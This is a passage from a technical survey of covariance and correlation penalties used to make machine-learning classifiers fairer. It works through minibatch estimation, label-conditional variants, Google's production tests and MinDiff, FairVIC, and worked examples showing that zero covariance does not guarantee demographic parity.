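The absolute value has a similar fault, because the covariance in a batch can have the wrong sign. In the example, about 20% of batches of four have a negative covariance although the true covariance is positive, and each of these batches pushes both groups in the wrong direction.

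Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, found the same obstacle across fairness penalties. Earlier minibatch methods had no guarantee of converging because there was no straightforward unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient. Their penalty measures the dependence between the decision and the attribute, each of which can have any number of categories. They rewrite it as a maximum over a matrix of auxiliary numbers, which turns the objective into a sum over cases. Training then alternates between adjusting the network's weights to lower the objective and adjusting the auxiliary numbers to raise it. They prove that this converges at any batch size, even one.

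The same device works for the squared covariance, because

Cov² = max over w of (2w Cov − w²),

with the maximum at w = Cov. For a fixed w, the expression is linear in the covariance and a minibatch can estimate it without bias. A simpler remedy is to draw two independent batches and multiply their estimates, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

### The training loop

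With the absolute penalty on the logit, training runs as follows.

```
zbar = mean of z over the full training set
repeat until training ends:
    draw a random minibatch B
    for each case i in B:
        f[i] = network(x[i])              # z is not an input
    fit  = mean over B of loss(f[i], y[i])
    cov  = mean over B of (z[i] - zbar) * f[i]
    J    = fit + lambda * abs(cov)        # or lambda * cov^2
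    grad = gradient of J with respect to the weights
    weights = weights - learning_rate * grad
```

Compared with ordinary training, this only adds computing `zbar` and `cov` and the extra term in `J`. Subtracting z̄ is important but easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues also study a penalty that skips this step and takes the absolute difference between the two groups' total scores, each divided by N. They state that covariance has half the influence of this penalty whenever the attribute is binary, but this is true only when the groups are the same size. If 10% of cases have z = 1 and everybody scores 1, the groups have identical scores and the covariance is zero, but the uncentred penalty is |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8.

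### Several attributes and many-valued attributes

With several attributes, the objective has one covariance term for each, and each term can have its own weight. A categorical attribute such as race becomes a set of yes-or-no variables, as in the original constraint. A numeric attribute such as age can be used directly, but the penalty then detects only a linear trend. In the Bank data, where the youngest and oldest clients were favoured, a covariance with raw age could miss most of the disparity.

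Combinations of attributes are harder to handle because q binary attributes define 2^q subgroups. Ten attributes give 1,024, many of them with few members or none. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, address this for clustering, where the aim is for each subgroup to be spread over the clusters in the same proportions as everyone else. For each subgroup, they compare the fraction of its members in each cluster with the fraction of the whole population in that cluster, sum the absolute differences, and multiply by the subgroup's share of the population. The result equals the sum, over clusters, of the absolute covariance between belonging to the subgroup and belonging to the cluster. The penalty is the largest result for any subgroup. There is no surrogate gap as long as each case belongs to a single cluster, though training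 allows fractional membership.

Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's population share stops tiny subgroups from dominating the penalty, since three people cannot be spread evenly over ten clusters. But it can also hide large disparities. Suppose the 1,024 subgroups are equal in size, and the algorithm puts all the men in one of two clusters and all the women in the other. Each subgroup's gap is 1 before weighting and about 0.001 after it, so the clustering looks almost perfectly fair, even though the weighted gap for sex alone is 0.5. Lee and colleagues therefore include the single attributes in the penalty alongside the subgroups.

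### Models with several outputs

A model that chooses among more than two options has no single score. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest class probability instead, for image tasks with five classes and as few as 25 training images. This is a weak substitute because the largest probability measures the model's confidence, not which class it chose. If a network assigned one group to class A and the other to class B with equal confidence, the covariance would be zero.

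Taking the covariance with every output avoids this. A current example, from November 2026, is the work of Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, on rules that choose one of K treatments for each person, where a treatment may be a drug or a marketing email. Their network has K − 1 outputs, u₁ to u_{K−1}, and the penalty is the average squared covariance:

(1/(K−1)) Σⱼ Cov(uⱼ, z)².

Each treatment's score is a fixed weighted sum of these outputs, and the rule picks the treatment with the highest score. If all the covariances are zero, every treatment has the same mean score in both groups. With K = 2, there is only one output, and the penalty is the ordinary squared covariance penalty.

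Chen and colleagues combine the penalty with an adversary, a second model trained to predict z from the network's last hidden layer while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. In theory, the decisions become independent of z if this training succeeds perfectly. Because adversarial training is often unstable, they include the covariance term as a safeguard. Unlike the network in the loop above, theirs takes z as an input, which allows disparate treatment.

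In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used data on 64,000 customers from a trial of three email strategies, with past purchases of women's merchandise as the sensitive attribute. They measured disparity as half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' assignment rates for each strategy. The conventional method with the highest estimated visit rate, 18.4%, had a disparity of 0.50. FairITR reached 18.3% with a disparity of 0.05. Disparity rose when they removed either the covariance term or the adversary, and it was highest without both. The covariance term was also easier to tune than the adversary. Disparity fell steadily as the covariance term's weight increased, to about 0.02 at a weight of 10, whereas increasing the adversary's weight beyond 0.05 generally made disparity worse.

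### When the attribute is missing

Privacy rules or oversight often leave z unrecorded. If only some cases lack z, Bendekgey and Sudderth keep those cases in the predictive loss and leave them out of the penalty. They did this with Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, inferring gender from first names and treating it as unknown when they could not infer it. The penalty then equalises the groups only among people whose z is known. This is enough if those people resemble the rest, which is doubtful when people choose whether to disclose z.

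The approach fails when very few cases have a recorded sensitive attribute. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (2023) compares training on the Adult dataset with the attribute known for everyone and with it known for a random sample of under 1% of people. With the sample, unfairness did not fall below a certain level however tight the constraint was. This is probably because a model can equalise its scores among a few hundred people without doing so for everyone else.

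*Say No to the Discrimination* fills the gaps with estimates. A separate network learns to predict z from the recorded cases, and the penalty uses its predictions ẑ for the others. Errors in ẑ do little harm if they are unrelated to the score within each group, because then

Cov(ẑ, f) = (P(ẑ = 1 | z = 1) − P(ẑ = 1 | z = 0)) × Cov(z, f).

An estimator that is right for 80% of each group gives a factor of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The penalty is weaker than with the true attribute, but it is zero at the same point. On Pokec-z, a social-network data set, the method reduced the parity gap from 9.9 percentage points to 0.9, while accuracy fell from 70.2% to 70.0%. The method also included an adversary, so the reduction can't be attributed to the covariance term alone.

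*Say No to the Discrimination* argues that the condition on the errors generally holds because the two networks share no weights. This is not convincing, since both networks learn from the same features. In the loan example, guessing z = 1 for everyone in district A and z = 0 for everyone in district B is right for 80% of each group, but within each group the district determines which guesses are wrong, and it also affects the score. Suppose the model also uses years in the job (tenure), which average 8 for z = 1 and 6 for z = 0 in both districts. Average tenure is then 7.6 years in A and 6.4 in B. For the score to have zero covariance with the guess, the weight on district B must be 1.2 times the weight on tenure. With these weights, the score's covariance with the true attribute is still 0.32 times the tenure weight.

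If nobody's protected attribute z is known, a developer can penalise the covariance between the model's scores and features related to z. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) describes the penalty Σₖ λₖ |Cov(xₖ, f)|, summed over those features. Experts can set the weights λₖ, or they can be learned during training. In the loan example, if district is the only related feature, a strong penalty would equalise the districts' mean scores.

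Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, object that features are rarely correlated with z strongly enough to replace it. They train a generative model that condenses the related features into a few hidden numbers meant to represent z, and penalise the absolute covariance between each number and each class probability. For sex in the Adult data, the related features were age, relationship and marital status. The model has no recorded values of z to learn from, so only the developer's choice of features ties these numbers to sex, and they may partly represent age instead.

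## Correlation penalties and penalties on error rates

Shrinking every score lowers a covariance penalty, even if the scores become no fairer. Penalizing the correlation instead fixes this, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Both penalties push a model toward demographic parity, which is a poor target if the labels are trustworthy. To target equality of opportunity instead, developers compute the penalty only among cases that share a true label. Google made both changes in a classifier it ran in production, and later replaced the correlation with a stricter measure.

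### Dividing by the standard deviations

Multiplying every score in the eight-person example by 0.1 cuts the covariance from 0.25 to 0.025 without changing any decisions. A network can therefore lower a covariance penalty by making less confident predictions for everyone, and this reduces the total loss as long as the predictive loss rises by less than the penalty falls.

A network cannot reduce a correlation penalty, λ|Corr(z, f)|, by scaling down its scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.25 and the standard deviations are 0.5 for the attribute and 1.5 for the scores, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.33 at any scale. A given λ is therefore roughly comparable between two networks whose logits have different ranges.

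Normalising also weakens the effect of group size. With p again the share of cases with z = 1, and m₁ and m₀ the groups' mean scores,

Corr(z, f) = √(p(1−p)) × (m₁ − m₀)/sd(f).

For the race category "Other" in the Adult data, the correlation is about 6 times smaller than it would be if the groups were the same size, with the same difference in means and the same spread. The covariance is 32 times smaller.

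The push on each score is no longer uniform within a group. For a positive correlation, the slope of the penalty with respect to one score is

(λ/(N sd(f))) × [(zᵢ − z̄)/sd(z) − Corr × (f(xᵢ) − f̄)/sd(f)].

In the example, this is 0.037λ for the person with z = 1 and a score of 2, and 0.111λ for the person with z = 1 and a score of −2. Training lowers both scores, but the second falls three times as fast. In the other group, training raises the highest score fastest. Both effects widen the spread of the scores, which reduces the correlation even if the difference in means stays the same.

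The correlation is undefined when all scores are equal, because its denominator is then zero. When the scores are nearly equal, the factor 1/sd(f) makes the penalty's gradient very large. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero, but when the scores are tiny, the penalty again depends on their scale.

Minibatches make the ratio noisy. A batch of two people, one from each group, always has a correlation of 1 or −1 unless their scores are equal. At a batch size of 64, the absolute correlation averages about 0.10 even if the true correlation is zero. If a batch has only one group, the correlation is undefined because sd(z) is zero. A minibatch can estimate the signed covariance without bias, but not the correlation, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages.

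### Conditioning on the true label

For equality of opportunity, the developer computes the covariance among the cases with a given label k:

Covₖ(z, f) = (1/Nₖ) Σ_{i: yᵢ = k} (zᵢ − z̄ₖ) f(xᵢ).

Nₖ is the number of cases with label k, and z̄ₖ is the share of them with z = 1. The penalty λ|Cov₁| is meant to reduce the gap between the groups' false negative rates, and λ|Cov₀| the gap between their false positive rates. Adding both terms targets equalized odds. Dividing each covariance by the product of its two variables' standard deviations among the same cases gives the corresponding correlation penalty.

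In the loan example, suppose a model reproduces the clerks' decisions perfectly, with a score of 2 for everyone they approved and −2 for everyone they refused. The mean score is −0.8 in the group with z = 1, where the clerks approved 30%, and 0.4 in the other group, where they approved 60%. The ordinary covariance is therefore −0.30, and a parity penalty would push the model away from these scores. Both label-conditional covariances are zero, because everyone with the same label has the same score, so a penalty on them would also be zero.

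The sum should use z̄ₖ, not the overall mean z̄. Among the 90 people the clerks approved, 30 have z = 1, so z̄₁ is 1/3. With the overall mean of 1/2, the sum would be −0.33 even though all 90 have the same score, and training would adjust the network to correct a difference that does not exist.

Conditioning on the label leaves fewer cases for each estimate. If positive labels are rare, many minibatches will have few or no positive cases from the smaller group. Drawing a separate batch from the cases with the relevant label helps, but it cannot make up for a training set that has too few of them.

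### Counting only misclassified cases

The label-conditional covariance still includes cases that the model gets right. Very low scores for some of a group's negative cases can cancel out false positives among the others. In a separate 2017 paper, which their 2019 article extends, Zafar and colleagues avoided this by counting only misclassified cases. With labels of 1 and −1, they replaced the score with

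g(y, x) = min(0, y f(x)).

The function g is zero when the score is on the correct side of the boundary, and otherwise it is minus the score's distance from zero. The constraint keeps the covariance between the group attribute z and g within a bound. Summing over all cases targets the overall error rate, summing over only the actual negatives targets false positives, and summing over only the actual positives targets false negatives. The covariance is a proxy for differences in these error rates, because one false positive with a score of 3 counts as much as three with a score of 1.

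The 2017 version averaged over the whole data set even when it targeted false positives, and the 2019 article corrects this. Suppose each group has 100 members, of whom 80 in one group and 40 in the other have negative labels. If each group has eight false positives, all with the same score, the 2017 covariance is zero even though the false positive rates are 10% and 20%. The corrected version averages only over members with negative labels and centres z on its mean among them, so the covariance is no longer zero.

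The constraint is no longer convex. For a linear classifier, g is a concave function of the weights, so one group's terms in the sum are concave and the other's are convex, as with any curved surrogate. (The 2019 article calls g convex, but this makes no difference to the method.) Zafar and colleagues use a convex-concave heuristic, which replaces the concave part with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats from the new weights. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so any weights that satisfy the new constraint also satisfy the original one.

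The result may be only a local optimum, so the trade-off between loss and covariance is no longer guaranteed to be Pareto optimal. Standard convex-concave solvers could not handle the business-necessity formulation, which minimises the covariance under a cap on the loss. Zafar and colleagues also did not find an easy conversion for error rates among people who receive the same decision, such as the share of approved borrowers who default, because the set of people in the sum changes with the weights.

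A neural network's loss is already non-convex, and −g can be added to it directly because −g is differentiable almost everywhere. But only misclassified cases contribute to its gradient. At a false positive rate of 2%, a batch of 64 negative cases contains about one false positive.

### A production test at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies a label-conditional correlation penalty to a classifier at Google. The model predicts whether an item breaks a product policy, and Google takes adverse action against items that score above a threshold. A positive decision therefore harms the user, and a false positive penalises a user who followed the policy. Several human reviewers rate a small sample of items between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict their average rating. Few users share their demographic details, so Google could use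 the sensitive attribute only in training and evaluation.

Beutel and colleagues compared the false positive rate for each of two unnamed groups with the rate for everyone else. Their plain equality-of-opportunity measure is the ratio of these rates on items sampled in proportion to their usage. For the original linear model, the ratio was 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2.

The plain ratio of false positive rates reflects both how the model treats the groups and how difficult each group's items are. Among items that followed the policy, Group 1 had relatively more with ratings close to the threshold, where reviewers themselves were unsure. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of easy items and 10% of hard ones, regardless of who posted them. If half of one group's items are hard and a tenth of the other's are, the false positive rates are 5.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.9.

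Beutel and colleagues therefore defined conditional equality of opportunity, which compares the groups within bands of reviewer rating and then averages over the bands. The second set of ratios for the linear model, 2.62 and 1.76, almost certainly uses this metric. The paper does not label the ratios that way, but they accompany plots of false positive rates by rating. The metric depends heavily on the reviewers. If prejudice made them unsure about Group 1's items, conditioning on their ratings would hide part of the disparity. Beutel and colleagues assume that the ratings are unbiased and acknowledge that this is hard to check.

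They then replaced the linear model with a network with one hidden layer and added the penalty

λ|Corr(z, f)|, computed on a minibatch of items whose true rating is below the threshold.

(The printed formula multiplies two separate sums, but they evidently mean the ordinary correlation.) They compared this with adversarial training on the network's last hidden layer, a technique FairITR also uses. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

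| Model | Group 1 ratio | Group 2 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Network, no fairness term | 1.44 | 1.25 or 1.37 |
| Network with adversary for Group 1 | 1.04 | not reported |
| Network with correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Network with correlation penalties for both groups | not reported | 1.11 |

For Group 1, the larger model accounted for most of the improvement, and the correlation penalty removed nearly all of the remaining gap. Adversarial training did equally well and also lowered Group 1's false positive rate. Beutel and colleagues preferred the correlation penalty because adversarial training was sometimes unstable, though they give no figures on how often it failed.

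The results for Group 2 are less encouraging. The move to a network reduced the ratio but raised the false positive rate both for Group 2 and for everyone else. To test whether fairness transfers between groups, Beutel and colleagues measured Group 2's ratio after training with the penalty for Group 1 only. It fell from 1.37 to 1.31, which they call a very slight improvement. (They give the plain network's ratio as 1.25 elsewhere and do not explain the difference.)

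With a penalty for each group, the ratio of Group 2's false positive rate to everyone else's fell to 1.11, but Group 2's own rate did not fall. The rate for everyone else must therefore have risen, by at least 13% if the starting ratio was 1.25 and 23% if it was 1.37. The penalty does not prevent this because it depends on how the groups compare, not on how many errors each one has. Beutel and colleagues call for work on improving a group's accuracy as well as closing the gap.

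Google withheld the absolute rates as sensitive, so a ratio of 1.44 could mean a difference of several percentage points or a few hundredths of a point. The paper also gives no accuracy figures, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the correlation does not provably reduce the gap in false positive rates, and their evidence for the penalty comes only from this one system.

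### Google's replacement for correlation

Google soon moved on from the correlation penalty. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, gave the name MinDiff to the general approach of penalising a difference between two groups' predictions on negative examples. Their new version measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares the whole distributions:

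MMD = (mean similarity within group 1) + (mean similarity within group 0) − 2 × (mean similarity across the groups).

The similarity of two predicted probabilities a and b is exp(−(a − b)²/l²), where l sets how close they must be to count as similar. If the groups have the same distribution of predictions, predictions are on average as similar across groups as within them, and the MMD is zero.

Suppose the two negative cases in one group have predicted probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two in the other both have 0.5. The means are equal, so the correlation is zero. With a threshold of 0.55, however, the false positive rates are 50% and 0%. With l = 0.1, the mean similarities are 0.51 and 1 within the groups and 0.37 across them, giving an MMD of 0.77. Prost and colleagues suggest that correlation falls short because it matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' predictions.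 With a binary attribute, it matches only the means, because zero correlation allows any variances.

One comparison of the correlation penalty and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty used the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a network with 64 hidden units. Without a fairness term, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. Results were averaged over 20 runs for each value of the penalty weight λ. At small values, the two penalties performed similarly. At large values, the correlation penalty could not reduce the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to 65%. MMD reduced the gap to less than 1 point with accuracy above 83%.

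The 65% figure probably reflects a training failure more than a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted a low income would be about 75% accurate and have no gap. The paper's formula also omits the absolute value around the correlation. If the code did too, a large λ would have rewarded the network for making the correlation negative.

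MMD has its own parameter to tune, l. Prost and colleagues found the best trade-off with l between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. Smaller values reduced accuracy and made the penalty react to any difference between the distributions.

They also tested both penalties in production. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty notably affected the main task. The ratio of 5.22 is much higher than the 1.05 that Beutel and colleagues reported. The two figures may come from different systems or metrics, but they suggest that a correlation penalty's success in one setting is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

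The other system was a recommender. The measure was how often the model ranked an item the user clicked above one the user did not click, and the penalty applied to the difference in score between the two items. The correlation penalty reduced the gap between groups by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of the remaining gap, for a total reduction of 86%.

In November 2020, Google released MinDiff in a public library. By then, it had launched improvements from this work in several content-moderation classifiers. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, report that adversarial training had too often caused models to degenerate, which made product teams wary. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the library's repository as archived, with the last changes in March 2023.

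### FairVIC's covariance term

Covariance itself remained in use. *Enhancing Fairness in Neural Networks Using FairVIC* (Barker, Bethell and Kazakov, April 2024) introduced FairVIC, which adds three terms to the loss, called variance, invariance and covariance. As printed, the variance and invariance terms contain only the sensitive attribute, so their gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero, and the method reduces to a covariance penalty on the predicted probability. With a single output, the covariance term equals √N|Cov(z, σ(f))|, where N is the batch size. The penalty therefore becomes stronger as the batch grows, and at the batch size of 256 used in the experiments it is 16 times the absolute covariance.

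Barker and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on three datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult, race in COMPAS and age in German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. The table gives the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's, and the larger of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Ratio of favourable rates | Largest error-rate gap |
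|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Unconstrained | 84.8% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Adult | FairVIC | 83.7% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | Unconstrained | 64.7% | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| COMPAS | FairVIC | 64.4% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| German Credit | Unconstrained | 70.5% | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| German Credit | FairVIC | 72.9% | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Barker and colleagues conclude that FairVIC improves every fairness metric, but on Adult the error-rate gap more than doubled. This is what one would expect from a penalty that ignores the true label. If b is the share of a group with a positive label, its rate of positive decisions is

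b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

In Adult, b is much higher for men than for women. If both groups had the same error rates, any useful model would give men positive decisions at a higher rate. Narrowing the gap in positive decision rates therefore widens the gap in error rates, unless the unconstrained model's errors already favoured men strongly enough. The label-conditional version is the better choice for a developer who wants similar error rates across groups.

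The networks also took the sensitive attribute as an input, which allows disparate treatment. On COMPAS, an explanation method estimated race's importance to the predictions at 0.023 without FairVIC and 0.006 with it. The importance of age category, another protected characteristic, rose from 0.003 to 0.030.

### Estimated groups in generalised linear models

*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, April 2026) applies both covariance and correlation when nobody's sensitive attribute is recorded. Its method, for generalised linear models such as ordinary and logistic regression, first fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several hidden groups and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each. It then regresses every feature on these probabilities and keeps the residuals, the part of each feature that the estimated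 groups do not explain linearly.

For numeric outcomes, Lin and Booth limit the share of variance in the predictions that the estimated groups explain. With two groups of known membership, this share is the squared correlation between prediction and group. For yes-or-no outcomes, they add a penalty that they call correlation-based, though they do not divide by the standard deviations. The penalty is the number of cases times the square root of the sum of squared covariances between the predicted probability and each group's membership probability. Because their predictive loss is also a sum over cases, the balance between loss and penalty does not depend on the size of the data set.

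On Adult, the estimated groups matched recorded sex only moderately. The estimate had a 70% chance of ranking a random member of one sex above a random member of the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On COMPAS, the figure for race was 62%. With λ = 0.3, accuracy on Adult fell from the unconstrained model's 85.6% to 83.7%, and the largest gap in error rates fell from 0.046 to 0.025. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%, and the gap fell from 0.242 to 0.130.

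Lin and Booth also report that the parity measure on Adult fell from 0.089 to 0.058. This is a reduction of 35%, although they describe it as an improvement of about 50% and the result as close to zero. The comparison is also unreliable, because they measure their own method with a weighted difference between the estimated groups and the other methods with the ordinary parity gap.

Their simulations show more clearly when such a penalty reduces accuracy the most. They generated data with three yes-or-no features, two of which carried information about the hidden group, and raised λ from 0 to 3. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature tied to the group, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30%. When it depended mainly on the unrelated feature, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%, because the penalty could reduce the group differences while leaving most of the useful information.

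## What zero covariance does and does not guarantee

Covariance penalties act on scores, but their purpose is to equalise decisions. Using them this way assumes that a small covariance means the groups have similar average scores, and that similar average scores mean similar rates of positive decisions. The first assumption holds exactly for a binary attribute. The second does not hold in general, and the groups' rates of positive decisions can differ widely even when the covariance is exactly zero.

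### From covariance to average scores

The covariance equals p(1−p) times the difference between the groups' mean scores, m₁ − m₀, so it is zero exactly when the two means are equal. If one group is small, the means can differ widely even when the covariance is close to zero. A covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a difference in means of 0.04 between groups of equal size, but 1.3 between the race category "Other" in the Adult data and everyone else.

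### From average scores to decisions

Zero covariance between group membership z and the score does not guarantee equal rates of positive decisions. Suppose four people with z = 1 have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four with z = 0 have scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups have a mean score of zero, so the covariance is zero. But with the threshold at zero, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second get a positive decision. One score far from the threshold can offset three close to it in the mean, but it still counts as only one decision in the rate.

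Equal mean scores put no useful limit on the parity gap. If one group has 99 scores of 1 and one of −99, and the other group has the same scores with the signs reversed, the shares of positive scores are 99% and 1%, but the covariance between score and group is still zero.

Parity does not guarantee zero covariance either. Let the first group's scores be 5, 5, −1 and −1, and the second group's 1, 1, −1 and −1. Half of each group gets a positive decision, so parity holds exactly. The means are 2 and 0, so the covariance is 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. A covariance penalty would keep changing this model even though its decisions already satisfy parity, and a tight covariance constraint would rule it out.

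In their 2019 article, Zafar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that zero covariance does not imply parity. They also state that parity implies a covariance of approximately zero if the training set is large enough, which the last example contradicts. A larger training set would not change this, because a thousand copies of each person would leave the rates and the covariance unchanged. Considering only linear classifiers does not help either, because the scores in the example could be the values of a single feature with a weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues had already illustrated both failures in 2018 with two data sets. In the first, the difference in average distance from the boundary was 0 and the parity gap was 0.25. In the second, the difference was 0.5 and the parity gap was 0.

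The 2019 article gives a counterexample with a single feature and a boundary at zero. Ten men are split evenly between the two sides, at equal distances from the boundary. Five women are at −1 and one is at 5. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between gender and signed distance from the boundary is zero, yet half of the men and only 17% of the women get a positive decision. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to the outlier at 5 and suggest that one might remove such outliers before training.

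Removing outliers does not guarantee parity, because a gap can arise without them. If 60% of one group score 2 and 40% score −3, while 40% of the other group score 3 and 60% score −2, both groups have a mean of zero and no outliers, but the parity gap is 20 percentage points.

Zero covariance does guarantee equal rates at every threshold if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ at most in location, because equal means then make the distributions identical. However, the penalty does not force the distributions to have the same shape.

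### Covariance with the decision itself

The inference also holds if one computes the covariance from decisions instead of scores. The mean of a yes-or-no decision is the rate of positive decisions, so

Cov(z, ŷ) = p(1−p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the groups' rates. Zero covariance is then the same thing as exact parity. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, put this in terms of independence: two binary variables with zero covariance are independent. In the example with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, the covariance with the decision is 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, although the covariance with the score is zero.

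Gradient descent cannot use this version, because decisions have no useful gradient. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic avoid the problem by adjusting a model after training. They keep its scores and choose, for each case i, a probability hᵢ of a positive decision. The probabilities minimise

Σ [(γ/2)hᵢ² − f(xᵢ)hᵢ],

subject to a bound on the covariance between h and z. This covariance is linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex and the bound applies to the decisions themselves, on average over the random draws. The number γ sets the width of the band of scores in which decisions are random. The disadvantage is that the finished rule needs each person's sensitive attribute, which is disparate treatment.

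Even exact parity between two groups allows large gaps within parts of the population. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove that no deterministic classifier can have zero covariance within every possible subgroup, unless it gives practically everyone the same decision or the features carry no information about z. In the loan example, suppose a model approves half of each group in each district, and so half of each group overall. The applicants it approved in district A and those it refused in district B together form a subgroup of 100 people, in which it approved 80% of those with z = 1 and 20% of those with z = 0. This subgroup is artificial, but the theorem means that a developer has to name the subgroups that matter before trying to equalise them.

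### Adding a constant to every score

Adding the same number b to every score leaves the covariance unchanged, because the deviations of z sum to zero:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(f(xᵢ) + b) = Cov(z, f) + (b/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) = Cov(z, f).

It does change decisions, since it has the same effect as lowering the threshold by b. With the scores 1, 1, 1, −3 and −1, −1, −1, 3, the results are:

| Constant added | Positive decisions, z = 1 | Positive decisions, z = 0 | Parity gap | Covariance |
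|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Correlation has the same defect as covariance, because adding a constant to every score does not change the standard deviation either. In a neural network, this constant is the bias of the output unit. Neither penalty has a gradient with respect to this bias, so the predictive loss alone determines where the threshold falls among the scores.

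Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove this both for the covariance constraint and for a version that Donini and colleagues proposed in 2018, which differs only by a constant factor. They also demonstrate it on 600 artificial points, where shifting a linear boundary without rotating it changed the parity gap but not the constraint's value.

There is an exact statement of what equal means do guarantee. The difference in means is the parity gap added up over all possible thresholds t:

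m₁ − m₀ = ∫ [P(f > t | z = 1) − P(f > t | z = 0)] dt.

In the example, the gap is 0.5 for thresholds between −1 and 1, and −0.25 for thresholds between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. Multiplying each gap by the width of its range and adding the results gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. Zero covariance therefore means that gaps favouring one group at some thresholds cancel gaps favouring the other group elsewhere, but it does not limit the gap at the threshold in use.

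### Experiments with flexible classifiers

How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Lohaus and colleagues tested the covariance constraint on six data sets: CelebA, Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, a data set on crime in American communities, and German Credit. The training sets ranged from 700 cases for German Credit to 10,000 for CelebA, Adult and the Dutch census. None of the classifiers used the sensitive attribute as a feature.

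The classifiers used kernels, with up to 1,000 training cases as reference points. A linear kernel gives a flat decision boundary. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity falls with distance, so the boundary can bend around small clusters of cases. Training minimised the hinge loss, which is zero once a score is at least 1 on the correct side, plus a penalty on large weights. Lohaus and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so the covariance on the training data had to be zero. They chose the strength of the weight penalty and the width of the RBF kernel by cross-validation for accuracy, and repeated every experiment ten times.

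The table gives average results on the CelebA test set, where the target was smiling and the sensitive attribute was sex. SearchFair, the paper's own method, adjusts a penalty weight until the measured parity gap is close to zero.

| Method | Kernel | Difference in mean scores | Parity gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Linear | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Covariance constraint | Linear | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
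| SearchFair | Linear | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Unconstrained | RBF | 0.46 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Covariance constraint | RBF | 0.02 | 0.17 | 15% |
| SearchFair | RBF | 0.38 | 0.01 | 17% |

With the linear kernel, the constraint removed 96% of the difference in mean scores but only 4 percentage points of the 25-point parity gap. SearchFair nearly closed the gap but left most of the difference in means. These are the same two failures as in the invented examples. The results for equality of opportunity were similar. With the RBF kernel, the constraint on cases with a positive label reduced the difference in means from 0.18 to 0.06, but the gap in true positive rates stayed at 16 points.

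The constraint did better on Adult and the Dutch census, at least for simple models. It gave reasonably small gaps with the linear kernel but failed with the RBF kernel. On Adult, the classifiers that did reach parity predicted the same label for almost everyone. On CelebA, the RBF kernel gave a slightly smaller gap than the linear kernel, but the gap was still large.

In a separate experiment on Adult, Lohaus and colleagues trained RBF classifiers on 1,000 cases and varied both the covariance bound and the strength of the weight term. When the weight term was weak, which allows a complex model, tightening the covariance bound had no effect on the parity gap. A tighter bound reduced the gap only for simpler models. Model complexity therefore affected fairness more than the constraint did.

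Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few selected cases. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the group with z = 1, 60 have a score of 1 and 40 have a score of −1. In the other group, 30 have a score of 1 and 70 have a score of −1. The mean scores are 0.2 and −0.4, and the parity gap is 30 percentage points. Closing the gap by raising scores in the second group means approving 30 more people, and each approval is an error if that person's label is negative.

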